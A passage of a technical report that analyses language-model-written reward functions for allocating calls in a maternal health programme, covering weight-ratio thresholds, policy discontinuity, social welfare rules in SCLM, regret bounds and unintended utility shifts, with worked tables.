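With 20 calls, the allocation shifts gradually as the weight rises from 3.2 to 5, instead of jumping at a single weight. The first call to move goes from the last person on the default list, whose effect is 0.32, to the most responsive favoured arm, whose effect is 0.10, which requires a weight of 3.2. The last move replaces an effect of 0.40 with one of 0.08 and requires a weight of 5. A budget of 50 calls reaches further down both lists, so the required weights vary more, from 2 to 8. Outside that range, changing the weight still doesn't change the allocation.

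A real programme has a finite number of women, so its curve moves in small steps. Women also differ in how long their engagement lasts, and a call may do more for a woman who has stopped listening than for one who hasn't. In that case, she has a different index in each state, and her place in the ranking changes as she starts or stops listening. These differences spread the thresholds out. But a small sample has few thresholds. Among 48 women of whom two are favoured, a weight could change the order of only 92 pairs, so long flat stretches are likely. They could explain how a function with a ratio of 1.2 might score almost as well as one with a ratio of 21 in the DLM experiment.

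A search for weights can easily miss the slope. Behari and colleagues describe the language model's search as a choice among powers of some base, and found that the base was often ten. Ratios of 1, 10 and 100 would skip the slope in both of the last two columns, so the favoured group would get either no calls or all of them.

Their proof that such a search can find good weights also assumes that the outcome never gets worse when every weight moves closer to its true value or stays where it is. The four-to-one example violates this assumption. Suppose the true weights are 2 for the rest and 10 for the favoured group. A function with weights of 1 and 5 has the same ratio, so it produces the right calls. Correcting only the 1 to a 2 lowers the ratio to 2.5 and sends all 20 calls to the wrong group. A search that adjusts weights one at a time can go wrong this way because the allocation depends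 on the ratio between them.

### The same ratio in another population

Thresholds depend on how people respond to calls, so a ratio that changes the allocation in one district may not change it in another. In the following table, only the favoured group varies. The rest of the population keeps the first example's effect of 0.20 and carry-over (p1 − p0) of 0.4. The last three columns show how many of the 20 calls the favoured group gets at ratios of 1.2, 3 and 21.

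| Effect of a call, favoured group | Carry-over | Threshold | At 1.2 | At 3 | At 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the favoured group already gets every call under the default reward, so the request changes nothing. In the second row, the groups respond equally, and even a ratio of 1.01 would give the favoured group all the calls without reducing total engagement. Using the preference only to settle ties might be the most literal reading of "slight", but it drastically changes who gets called. The third and fourth rows differ only in how long engagement lasts. In the last row, a ratio of 21 to 1 is just enough to shift calls to the favoured group, and each engaged week gained there means 20 lost elsewhere.

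A health worker therefore can't learn what a 3-to-1 weighting means once and reuse it everywhere. Even in one programme, its meaning can change as women join and leave. The *Balancing Act* simulations could have shown how much this matters, because Verma and colleagues built three datasets that differ in how strongly each feature influences the effect of a call. But their main results are averages over all three, which hides any difference in how the same reward function behaved. The effects of calls were also synthetic, so the thresholds depended partly on the researchers' choices.

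Once the ratio is above every threshold, the planner first calls the favoured women whom a call would help and uses only leftover calls for everyone else. Raising the ratio further has no effect. This differs from calling the whole favoured group first, because a favoured woman for whom a call makes no difference has an index of zero at any ratio and never moves ahead of a woman whom a call would help.

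The budget determines how far down the ranking help reaches. In the four-to-one example with 120 calls instead of 20, the favoured group gets 20 calls below the threshold and 100 above it, and the rest get the remainder. With 200 calls, everybody gets one and the weights no longer matter. The ranking matters more when the budget is smaller, so a badly chosen ratio affects programmes with few callers the most.

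When a reward function gives large weights to more than one group, the ratio between those weights can also affect the allocation, though nobody may have considered it. For the request about the youngest and oldest women, one DLM function gave weights of 14.1 to the youngest, 10.1 to the oldest and 0.1 to everyone else. The difference between 14.1 and 10.1 probably matters little when the planner compares a woman in either favoured group with one weighted 0.1. But if the two favoured groups contain more women than there are calls, the planner chooses mainly between those groups, and the ratio that matters is 14.1 to 10.1, or about 1.4, even though the request gave no reason to prefer either group.

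### When a small change in reward can change the best policy

Xu (2025) studied such jumps mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*, which is about training language models, not allocation. The state is the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. Xu examined whether a small change in the reward can cause a large change in what the model should write.

The theorems cover a wider class of problems. They require compact sets of states and actions (any finite set qualifies), transition probabilities that vary continuously, and a discount factor g below 1. The distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between them over all states and actions. Under these conditions, Xu shows that the best achievable values change gradually with the reward. If two rewards differ by at most ε, the values differ by at most ε/(1 − g), which is 10ε for g = 0.9.

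A small change in the reward can change the best policy abruptly. The policy changes continuously at a given reward if every state has exactly one best action under that reward and all rewards close to it. If some state has more than one best action, but finitely many, then any rule that picks one of them is discontinuous at that reward, and so is picking among them at random with equal probability. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a tiny amount and works backwards to a reward that would produce the new value. This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + g) times that amount, but under it the state has only one best action.

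A planner either calls a woman or doesn't, so its choice can't change by a small amount. Where the best policy is continuous in the reward, it must therefore stay the same for all nearby rewards. These flat stretches end at ties between policies. In the four-to-one example, the tie is at a ratio of exactly 4, and moving the ratio from 3.9 to 4.1 reverses the whole allocation.

A week of calls can earn the planner 6.7 points from the rest or 1.7 times the ratio from the favoured group, and these are equal at a ratio of 4. Someone who watched only the planner's total reward while raising the ratio would therefore see no jump at 4, even though the calls' contribution to ordinary engagement had just fallen by three quarters.

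Ties matter to a programme only when they are between women whom it would treat differently. In this example each call adds a fixed amount whatever else happens, so the index policy is exactly optimal and the theorems apply to it. Any 20 women from the better group are an equally good choice, so there are ties at every ratio and the policy is technically discontinuous everywhere. A tiny bonus for one woman would get her a call every week in place of another woman just like her. Group weights can't cause that swap, and it wouldn't change the group's total.

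Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. The policy then gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its value, so a small change in reward can change these probabilities only a little. A planner could do something similar by drawing the weekly calls in a lottery weighted by exp(index/0.05). In the four-to-one example, the favoured group would get about 4 of the 20 calls at a ratio of 3, 10 at a ratio of 4 and 16 at a ratio of 5. The drawback is that some calls always go to women with lower indices.

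The theory gives conditions under which a jump can occur, but not how often jumps happen. For evidence, Xu trained a large model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality, then changed the safety model slightly and trained again. Scores on several safety and values benchmarks shifted substantially. But Xu reports only one trained model for each setting, and acknowledges that random noise in training, which the theory leaves out, causes differences between runs by itself, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the safety model from the effect of noise.

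### What training adds to the uncertainty

Another experiment from outside allocation shows that weights can be unreliable when a system has to learn its policy. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward was a weighted sum of three automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, and most versions of the reward included a penalty of −1 for an invalid diagram. The syntactic score measures whether a diagram follows the notation's rules, the pragmatic score whether it is simple enough to read, and the semantic score how closely it matches a reference diagram.

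The researchers compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weightings that each emphasised one score. The table shows how the emphasised score changed in models first trained on example diagrams.

| Emphasised score | Llama, equal weights | Llama, 3:1:1 | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Pragmatic | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Semantic | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

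Llama got worse at whatever the reward emphasised. It also produced only 38 valid diagrams out of 105 when the emphasis was semantic, compared with 102 under equal weights. Qwen improved only on the pragmatic score, and its syntactic score fell from 0.888 to 0.812 in the same run.

If training had found the best policy for each reward, extra weight could hardly have lowered the emphasised score. The argument about F and O applies here too, apart from a small complication caused by the fixed penalty for invalid diagrams. The scores come from new descriptions, not the training data, but the drop from 0.926 to 0.662 is too large for that alone to explain. More likely, training got stuck. Rombach and colleagues suggest this could result from how the algorithm learns. It generates four diagrams for each description and learns from how each one's reward compares with the average of the four. If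 all four have similar syntactic scores, a reward dominated by syntax gives it little to learn from except noise. They didn't test this explanation separately.

A control in the same study makes the weights look less important. To check whether the code itself affects the result, the researchers wrote the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical ways. Llama's syntactic score was 0.926 with one version and 0.869 with the other. When they skipped the example diagrams and trained Llama directly, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, although these averages cover only the 88 and 39 diagrams that were valid. The second gap, 0.175, is two thirds as large as the collapse under the syntactic emphasis, even though both versions use the same weights.

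The significance tests can show that two trained models differ, but not that their rewards are the reason. The gap between 0.926 and 0.869 was highly significant (p < 0.00002), even though the two rewards were the same. The same limit applies to the comparisons between weightings. Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weighting "consistently outperforms" targeted weighting, but their formal comparisons of weights cover only the models that had seen examples first. In the directly trained Llama, the semantic emphasis scored higher than equal weights on all three measures. The only unequal ratio they tried was 3:1:1, and they note that a milder one might not fail.

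For the calling programme, the danger depends on how the system turns a reward into a policy. Someone using a planner that computes Whittle indices can predict every jump in the allocation, apart from errors in the estimated effect of a call. DLM instead trains a neural network on only 500 simulated steps per arm, and near a threshold the competing allocations yield almost the same reward. At a ratio of 4.1, giving all the calls to the favoured group yields only 2.5% more reward from those calls than giving them all to the rest, so a small training error can produce the opposite allocation. The rule that only ratios matter is also less reliable with a network, because it may learn the same best policy more easily from small weights than from large ones, or the reverse.

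Behari and colleagues averaged their scores over 200 runs, which smooths out chance differences between runs, but a programme would probably use a single trained policy. Anyone comparing two sets of weights in a trained system would first need to train it several times with the same weights, to see how much the allocation of calls varies from one training run to the next.

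## Choosing a reward function when priorities conflict

When a request names two groups, each candidate reward function balances them differently, so choosing a candidate also decides which group gains more. DLM leaves that choice to the language model. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues plotted candidates for two such requests, with one group's gain on each axis, and found two kinds of bad choice.

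One problem was that DLM chose inconsistently. On a request for older women and women with little education, it picked functions from very different parts of the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one objective without losing on another. Some of these picks clearly favoured one group, although the request didn't rank the two. The other problem was that, on a request for older women and women with low incomes, DLM picked functions that were not on the front at all, and some of them harmed one group while strongly benefiting the other. Somebody might want a lopsided function from the front, but a person who cares only about these two groups has no reason to choose a function off it, because another candidate does better for one group without doing worse for the other.

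### Separating the writing from the choosing

Verma and colleagues address this problem with the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM). A language model still writes the reward functions, but a separate component, the adjudicator, makes the final choice among them.

The generator is the DLM loop, run for five rounds of four candidates, but SCLM puts all 20 candidates into the pool, including those the model passed over. A scorer then rates every candidate on every clause of the request, where a clause is a single objective such as "prioritise older mothers". A social welfare function, which the user chooses, combines each candidate's scores into one number, and SCLM selects the candidate with the highest number.

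The pool of candidate reward functions can offer less choice than its size suggests. For a request to favour young mothers and mothers with little education, the paper prints two candidates that differ only in whether they join the conditions with "and" or a multiplication sign. Their simulated results are identical to two decimal places in all 19 groups. Both reward only women who meet both conditions. Neither adds separate rewards for each condition, and an adjudicator can't choose that compromise unless the generator writes it.

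Social choice studies how to combine voters' conflicting preferences. Here the clauses of the request are the voters and the reward functions are the candidates, so the number of votes depends on how someone words the request. "Prioritise poor mothers, mothers with little money and older mothers" contains three clauses, two of which mean the same thing. A rule that adds up the scores counts poverty twice, but the repetition has no effect if the rule uses only the lowest score.

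### Three rules and three candidates

The welfare functions in SCLM belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For a candidate with scores s_1 to s_n on the n clauses, it is

f_p(s) = [(s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

for any p up to 1, except at two points that need their own definitions. The formula requires every score to be above zero. Three values of p give the rules that Verma and colleagues tested:

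- p = 1 is the utilitarian rule. It gives the average score, so the candidate with the highest sum wins.
- p = 0 is the Nash rule. The formula would divide by zero here, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, (s_1 × … × s_n)^(1/n), so the candidate with the highest product wins.
- p = −∞ is the egalitarian rule. As p falls, low scores count for more and more, until only the lowest one matters. The candidate with the highest minimum wins.

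In the following invented pool, the scores are percentage gains in engagement over the default policy for low-income mothers and for older mothers.

| Candidate | Low-income | Older | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 2 | 23 | 42 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 19 | 22 | 57 | 3 |

All three candidates are on the Pareto front. A has the highest sum, while B has the highest product and the highest minimum. For p between 0 and 1, A wins above about 0.67, B wins below about 0.56, and C wins in between.

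A user can also give some clauses more weight than others. Unlike the weights inside a reward function, these clause weights affect only which finished candidate is chosen. If the score for older mothers is multiplied by w, A's total is 21 + 2w and C's is 3 + 19w, so C scores higher when w exceeds 18/17, or about 1.06. Valuing older mothers 6% more than low-income mothers therefore cuts the low-income group's gain from 21% to 3%.

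No clause weight w gives B the highest weighted sum. B scores higher than A only if 10 + 9w > 21 + 2w, which requires w above 1.57, and higher than C only if 10 + 9w > 3 + 19w, which requires w below 0.7. This happens because the point halfway between A and C, (12, 10.5), is better than B on both clauses, and a candidate beaten by such a mixture can't have the highest weighted sum. A user who wants an even balance and keeps adjusting the weights will switch between A and C without ever getting B.

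Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants. A programme could choose between A and C by coin toss before it starts, and the expected gains would be 12% and 10.5%, both higher than under B. But the outcome would still be A or C, with one group gaining almost nothing. B's lower expected gains are worth accepting only for someone who objects to that outcome in itself.

Clause weights need more care under the Nash and egalitarian rules. Verma and colleagues write out the weighted formula only for the sum. Under the Nash rule, multiplying one clause's scores by w multiplies every candidate's product by w, so the winner stays the same. The weight has to be an exponent, as in s_1 × s_2^w. Under the egalitarian rule, multiplying has the opposite of the intended effect. If the older mothers' scores are multiplied by 6, A's scores become 21 and 12, B's become 10 and 54, and C's become 3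 and 114. A now has the highest minimum, although it does the least for older mothers. Multiplying a group's scores makes them less likely to be the minimum, which is the only score this rule counts. To protect a group more, the user must divide its scores instead.

These are value judgments, and SCLM's advantage over DLM is that a person makes them openly. *PRIORITY2REWARD*, by Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, presents a related application for bringing health workers' preferences into planning. A health worker may have no view on geometric means, but she could more easily compare A, B and C with the gain for each group listed beside them.

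### What the scores measure

A welfare function is only as good as the scores it combines. SCLM has two ways of producing them.

The simulation scorer first sends each clause through the DLM loop as a request of its own. For "prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers", this yields one reward function for low-income mothers and another for older mothers. Call the function for clause i R_i. The scorer then simulates the policy that a candidate R produces and adds up the R_i reward which that policy earns. The default policy, which values all mothers equally, serves as the baseline:

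score = (total for R − total for the default) / total for the default

Both totals count R_i reward. A score of 0.10 means that the candidate earns 10% more of it than the default policy does.

The language-model scorer prompts the model with the candidate's code, the clause and the simulated utility of each group, and the model returns a rating from 1 to 5. Verma and colleagues offer it as a quicker option because simulation can take a lot of computing time and a good R_i may not be available. The ratings are coarse. Two clauses give only nine possible sums, from 2 to 10, so at least three of any 20 candidates must share a sum.

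The objection that extra scoring takes too much time or computation is also weak at the scale of their experiment. Generating 360 candidates for one simulated population took about three hours on a machine with an M1 chip and 16 GB of memory, limited mainly by the cap on calls to the language model. Rating 20 candidates on two clauses would add 40 ratings. The simulation scorer may need no new simulations. In a two-state model, the R_i total is a weighted sum of the weeks that each kind of woman spends engaged, plus a constant, so a programme that recorded those weeks for every candidate could compute the score from them.

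The more serious difficulty is that the language model writes the standard SCLM uses to judge its other work. When Verma and colleagues asked it to favour women with "high education", it produced a function that rewards graduates but not postgraduates. If R_i had that fault, a candidate that moved calls from postgraduates to graduates would score well on that clause. Because the same misreading would apply to every candidate, running more simulations would not average it out. Verma and colleagues warn that the scorer becomes noisy when the single-clause rewards are poor.

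Even when R_i favours the right women, its form changes how much the clause counts. Suppose that under the default policy the favoured group has 100 engaged weeks and everyone else has 900. A candidate changes these to 120 and 870. Here are its scores under three clause rewards, all of which favour the same group:

| Clause reward | Default total | Candidate total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per engaged week in the favoured group only | 100 | 120 | 20% |
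| 3 points in the favoured group, 1 point for everyone else | 1,200 | 1,230 | 2.5% |
| The same, plus a flat point for each of 2,000 woman-weeks | 3,200 | 3,230 | 0.9% |

A flat reward doesn't change the best policy, but it makes every percentage smaller. If the language model writes the narrow form for one of a request's two clauses and the broad form for the other, the sum will mostly reflect the clause with the narrow form. Dividing by the default policy's total removes differences in the rewards' units, such as one using points worth ten times as much, but it doesn't remove these differences in form.

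A programme could avoid both problems by having a person write the clause rewards. For a group already defined in the data, such as the lowest income bracket, the function is just s × (lowest bracket). Writing a clause reward takes less skill than writing the full reward, because the person needn't decide how to weigh one group against another.

The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. Because scores measure change from the default policy, the egalitarian rule gives priority to the group with the smallest gain, which may not be the group with the lowest engagement. If one group listens 90% of the time and another 30%, a 5% gain counts the same for both.

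### The main experiment

Verma and colleagues tested SCLM on 12 composite requests, each naming two groups. The requests covered every combination of "low" and "high" for each pair of three features (age, income and education). Gemini Pro wrote the candidate reward functions. Each simulated population had 2,100 arms and 210 weekly calls, and the researchers averaged results over ten simulation runs.

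The experiments used two domains, with 15 populations in each. In the "real-world" domain, the women's features and their chances of listening without a call came from ARMMAN's records, but the effects of calls were synthetic. Everything in the synthetic domain was artificial. Each average therefore covers 180 results (12 requests times 15 populations).

The evaluation compared the winning reward functions using the percentage changes in the two groups' utility, because using SCLM's own scores would have been unfair to the other methods. It recorded both the sum of the two changes and the smaller one. The "low" and "high" groups each included only the most extreme bracket.

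The tables of full results label both groups of columns "Minimum of % change in utility", but the columns on the left must contain the sums. For utilitarian SCLM with simulation, the left column gives 21.5% and the other gives 2.2%. The smaller of two numbers can't be more than half their sum, so if 21.5% were the average minimum, the average sum would have to be at least 43%. Reading the left columns as sums also fits the order in which the text introduces the two measures.

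With that correction, these are the real-world results. The last column repeats the sum with "low" and "high" covering three brackets instead of one.

| Method | Sum, one bracket | Minimum, one bracket | Sum, three brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query to the language model | −0.9% | −7.3% | −10.4% |
| DLM | 6.2% | −5.3% | −8.7% |
| DLM with more guidance in the prompt | 4.3% | −5.0% | −9.4% |
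| SCLM, simulation, utilitarian | 21.5% | 2.2% | −3.4% |
| SCLM, simulation, Nash | 20.6% | 2.1% | −4.4% |
| SCLM, simulation, egalitarian | 11.5% | 2.1% | −0.4% |
| SCLM, language-model scorer, utilitarian | 8.7% | −6.5% | −8.3% |
| SCLM, language-model scorer, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% | −10.5% |
| SCLM, language-model scorer, egalitarian | 8.2% | −1.6% | −9.5% |

With simulation scores, SCLM beats DLM by a wide margin on all three measures under all three welfare functions. The difference between the first two columns gives the change for the better-served group. Under DLM, that group gains 11.5% on average while the other loses 5.3%, so a typical request for two groups helps one and harms the other. Under utilitarian SCLM, the better-served group gains 19.3% and the other gains 2.2%.

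SCLM with simulation also outperforms DLM in the synthetic domain, with sums of 28.9% (utilitarian) and 16.4% (egalitarian) against 3.9%. But the average minimum there is negative for every method, from −1.2% for egalitarian SCLM to −15.2% for a single query. On average, even egalitarian SCLM left one of the two named groups slightly worse off than if no one had made a request.

Part of SCLM's lead may come from its adjudicator comparing all 20 candidates at once, whereas DLM chooses among four at a time and passes only the winner to the next round as an example. Verma and colleagues conclude that better prompting isn't enough and that composite requests need an external component. To separate the effect of that component from the effect of having more candidates to choose from, they could have asked the language model to choose directly from all 20.

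### Where the claims need narrowing

Verma and colleagues state that SCLM still outperforms all three baselines when the language model does the scoring. This is true for both measures in the synthetic domain, but in the real-world domain only the egalitarian variant beats DLM on both. Its advantage in the sum disappears when "low" and "high" cover two or three brackets. The utilitarian variant has a higher sum than DLM but a lower minimum (−6.5% against −5.3%), and the Nash variant is worse than DLM on both measures, with the lowest minimum in the table. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the simulation scores, and moving the choice outside the language model helps little if the same model supplies the ratings.

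A second surprise is that the egalitarian rule didn't raise the minimum. With simulation scores, its minimum in the real-world domain was 2.1%, against 2.2% for the utilitarian rule. The reported 20 candidates for each request in each population suggest that both rules chose from the same pools. If so, an egalitarian rule using the evaluation measure would have had at least as high a minimum in every case. Its lower average minimum then shows that the scores differ from the evaluation measure. When "low" and "high" cover three brackets, the egalitarian rule has the higher minimum, −2.0% against −4.4%. The single-clause rewards may therefore have covered more than one bracket.

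On these figures alone, there is little reason to prefer the egalitarian rule. It cuts the better-served group's gain from 19.3% to 9.4% without helping the other group. However, Verma and colleagues report that it gave more balanced results on individual requests, which the averages don't show.

A small group can show a large percentage gain from a small change. In a simulation printed in the paper, women aged 51 to 60 have a total utility of 10.58, and the lowest income bracket has 126.82. One extra engaged week would raise the first total by about 9.5% and the second by 0.8%. The highest income bracket also has a small total, 11.09. Seven of the 12 requests name the oldest age group, the highest income bracket or both, so a few engaged weeks among a small number of women could contribute much of the average sum of 21.5%.

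With three brackets, the opposite problem arises, and every sum in the table is negative. The paper describes the trends as very similar, which is fair for the ranking of SCLM with simulation above DLM but less fair for the conclusion a programme would draw, because a request for two groups now lowers their combined percentage. This is probably because three brackets include nearly everybody. In the same printed simulation, the three lowest income brackets account for 85% of all utility and the three youngest age groups for 91%. The default policy already aims to maximise everyone's engagement, so a group that contains almost everyone can hardly gain from a different policy. Age also has only five bands, so women aged 31 to 40 count as both "low" and "high". The true effect of a sensible request probably lies between the two extremes. With two brackets, the sum is 10.6% for utilitarian SCLM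 and −0.5% for DLM.

The simulated effects of calls are harder to interpret. For each arm, the researchers multiplied three features by three effect weights and added the results. They drew the effect of a call from a normal distribution around that total, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and added it to the arm's chance of being engaged without a call. In the synthetic domain, each feature is a random number between 0 and 1. The paper defines the effect weights as numbers between 0 and 1 too, but prints these:

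| Dataset | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Average effect of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.5 | 1 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 10 | 4.75 |

The last column was calculated for this report by setting each feature to its average of 0.5. Adding 4.75 to a probability gives a number above 1, which can't be a probability. The code may clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, or the printed weights may differ from those the researchers used, but the paper describes neither.

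With clipping, about seven in eight arms in datasets 2 and 3 would have a mean effect above 1, so a call would make practically all of them certain to engage the following week. Differences between groups would then depend mostly on how often people listen without a call, and feature A or C would matter only where its value is very low. The real-world domain uses the same effect weights, with age, income and education in place of A, B and C. If the order carries over, the researchers built in a larger benefit for older women in dataset 2 and for educated women in dataset 3. These two datasets supply two thirds of the populations used for the headline results. The ranking of the methods may well stay the same after a correction, since all of them were tested on the same populations, but the sizes of the gains can't be used to forecast results in a real programme.

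### What the regret bound guarantees

Verma and colleagues also prove a guarantee about noisy scores. Let s be a candidate's true scores and t the scores that the adjudicator sees. Suppose there is a number a, between 0 and 1, such that for every clause and every candidate

a × s ≤ t ≤ s / a

With a = 0.9, each observed score is between 90% and 111% of the true one. Let R* be the candidate that would win on the true scores and R' the one that wins on the observed scores. Relative regret is the share of the best possible welfare that the mistake costs:

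regret = [f_p(s(R*)) − f_p(s(R'))] / f_p(s(R*))

The claim is that regret is never more than 1 − a². The proof needs two properties of the p-mean. Multiplying all scores by a positive number multiplies the p-mean by the same number, and raising a score never lowers the p-mean. Then

1. f_p(s(R')) ≥ a × f_p(t(R')), because every true score is at least a times the observed one.
2. f_p(t(R')) ≥ f_p(t(R*)), because R' won on the observed scores.
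3. f_p(t(R*)) ≥ a × f_p(s(R*)), because every observed score is at least a times the true one.

Putting the three together gives f_p(s(R')) ≥ a² × f_p(s(R*)), which is the claim.

For a = 0.9 the loss is at most 19%, and for a = 0.7 at most 51%. These bounds can't be lowered. With a = 0.9, for example, a candidate worth 100 and one worth 81 can both look like 90. If the language-model scorer makes a one-step error, such as rating a candidate 3 when it deserves 2, then a is at most 2/3, which allows a loss of 56%. Since a has to cover the worst error in the pool, one bad rating among 40 weakens the guarantee for all of them.

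The bound also limits only the loss in combined welfare, so it doesn't guarantee that each group's loss will be small. In the example pool, errors of 3% can make C look better than A under the sum. Choosing C would lower the total from 23 to 22, a regret of about 4%, which is within the 6% bound. But it would also reduce the low-income mothers' gain from 21% to 3%.

### When a score is negative

The proof assumes that scores are positive. But the simulation scores are percentage changes from the default policy, so they are negative whenever a candidate serves a clause worse than the default does. The negative minimums in the results suggest that this is common, although they come from the evaluation measure, not the scorer.

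No observed score can satisfy the noise condition when the true score is negative. If the true score is −10 and a = 0.9, the observed score would have to be at least −9 and at most −11.1. If the true score is zero, the observed score must also be exactly zero. Small positive scores meet the condition but make the guarantee nearly useless. If a candidate's true gain is 1% and the simulation shows 3%, an error of two percentage points, then a can be no higher than 1/3 and the bound allows a loss of 89%.

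Without the guarantee, the sum and the minimum still rank negative scores sensibly, but the product does not. If the example pool also included a candidate D that reduced low-income mothers' engagement by 10% and older mothers' by 12%, D's product would be (−10) × (−12) = 120. This is higher than B's 90, so the Nash rule would pick D, the only candidate that harms both groups.

The paper restricts the p-mean to strictly positive scores but gives no rule for negative ones. Verma and colleagues rescale scores to between 0 and 1 for clauses that guard against side effects or a fall in total engagement, but they describe no such step for clauses that prioritise a group.

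One repair is to divide the candidate's total by the default's and leave out the subtraction, so that a 21% gain becomes 1.21 and a 10% loss becomes 0.90. These ratios are positive as long as the clause rewards are. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which candidate has the highest sum or the highest minimum, but it does change the Nash choice:

| Candidate | Ratios | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.21 and 1.02 | 1.234 |
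| B | 1.10 and 1.09 | 1.199 |
| C | 1.03 and 1.19 | 1.226 |
| D | 0.90 and 0.88 | 0.792 |

D now comes last, as it should, but A wins instead of B. For small changes x and y, the product (1 + x)(1 + y) is almost the same as 1 + x + y, so the Nash rule becomes nearly identical to the utilitarian rule. Verma and colleagues found that the two rules performed very similarly with simulation scores. Their code would explain this if it multiplied ratios, but similar averages could have other causes.

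Using ratios makes the regret bound valid again, but the bound is too loose to be of much use. A's average ratio is 1.115. With a = 0.9, the bound allows any candidate whose average is at least 81% of that, or 0.903, to win, including one that reduces engagement by 9% in both groups. To rule out a winner that is no better than the default policy, a must be above 0.947, so every score in the pool must be within about 5% of its true value.

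## Checking the effect on people the request did not name

A request to favour low-income mothers can change how many calls go to women with different levels of schooling, even though it doesn't mention schooling. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues call this an unintended utility shift, a change in how engaged weeks are distributed across a feature the request left out. A priority can also lower engagement across the whole programme if the women it favours gain little from a call. Both can happen even when the language model translates the request perfectly.

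### How a priority on income changes calls by schooling

Suppose 80% of low-income mothers and 20% of the others have little schooling. A programme has 20 calls and splits them evenly between the two income groups. Then a new reward function sends all 20 to low-income mothers. If the calls within each income group reach women in proportion to their schooling, the result is this:

| Calls | To women with little schooling | To women with more schooling |
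|---|---|---|
| 10 to low-income mothers, 10 to others | 8 + 2 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 20 to low-income mothers | 16 | 4 |

Calls to better-educated women fall from 10 to 4. A reader of the code could easily miss this, because the function never refers to education. Similarly, in simulations by Verma and colleagues, the function that DLM chose for "Prioritize agents with low income" raised engagement among low-income women and lowered it among highly educated women.

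Preventing the shift would put low-income mothers with little schooling at a disadvantage. If the planner called only low-income mothers but kept 10 calls for better-schooled women, then among 100 low-income mothers, the 20 with more schooling would share 10 calls and the 80 with little schooling would share the other 10. A better-schooled woman would be four times as likely to get a call. To avoid this, a programme meant to help the poor may accept the fall from 10 to 4 calls for better-schooled women.

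Verma and colleagues attribute these shifts to correlations between features, but a shift can occur even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose each income group has 15 women with little schooling and 15 with more, and calls help the less-schooled women more. Under the default reward, all 20 calls go to less-schooled women. A steep priority for low income sends 15 calls to the less-schooled women in that group and the other 5 to its better-schooled women. The schooling mix shifts because the default policy selects for schooling indirectly, by choosing the women whom calls help most, and the priority restricts that choice.

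Moving calls to low-income mothers can also change the total gain. If every call adds two engaged weeks, giving all 20 calls to low-income mothers leaves the total at 40 weeks. But if a call adds one week for a low-income mother and three for anyone else, the total falls from 40 weeks under the even split to 20.

### The earth mover's distance

Verma and colleagues measure a shift with the earth mover's distance. If the engaged weeks in each band of a feature are a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn the old piles into the new ones, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

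For example, three income bands might have shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the default reward, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under a new one. The cheapest way to get from one to the other is to move 0.1 from the third band to the first. That is two steps, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. When the bands have an order and neighbours are one step apart, there is a formula:

EMD = |F_1 − G_1| + |F_2 − G_2| + …

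F_k and G_k are the combined old and new shares of the first k bands. F_1 is 0.3 and F_2 is 0.7, while G_1 is 0.4 and G_2 is 0.8, so the distance is again 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the 0.1 had come from the middle band, the distance would have been only 0.1.

The distance doesn't show who gained and who lost. Moving a share of 0.1 from the poorest band to the richest would give 0.2, the same as moving it the other way. The distance also stays small when a small group loses much of its share. In one simulation from Verma and colleagues, women in the top income bracket have about 1.3% of all utility. If they lost half of it to the bracket below, the distance would be only about 0.013. If every band lost a tenth of its engaged weeks, the shares wouldn't change and the distance would be zero.

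Measuring each feature separately can also hide losses. Suppose young poor women and older better-off women each lose 10 engaged weeks as a group, while older poor women and young better-off women each gain 10. The totals by age and by income stay the same, so both distances are zero, even though two of the four groups are worse off.

### Asking for fewer side effects, and scoring them

SCLM scores a pool of 20 candidate reward functions on every clause of a request. To limit side effects, the user can add a clause for each feature the request leaves out, to keep that feature's utility distribution as close as possible to the default. SCLM scores these clauses using the earth mover's distance between the candidate's distribution and the default one.

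Verma and colleagues tested this on 18 requests, six naming one group and 12 naming two. They used the simulation scorer and the utilitarian rule, which picks the highest sum of scores. For comparison, they asked DLM for the same thing in words at the step where the language model picks a candidate. The prompt explained what an unintended shift is and included the results of the default reward.

| Method | Gain, real-world data | Shift, real-world data | Gain, synthetic data | Shift, synthetic data |
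|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6.8% | 0.302 | 0.1% | 1.150 |
| DLM, asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 | −1.9% | 1.173 |
| SCLM | 13.1% | 0.316 | 9.3% | 1.218 |
| SCLM, shifts scored | 15.4% | 0.099 | 10.0% | 0.239 |

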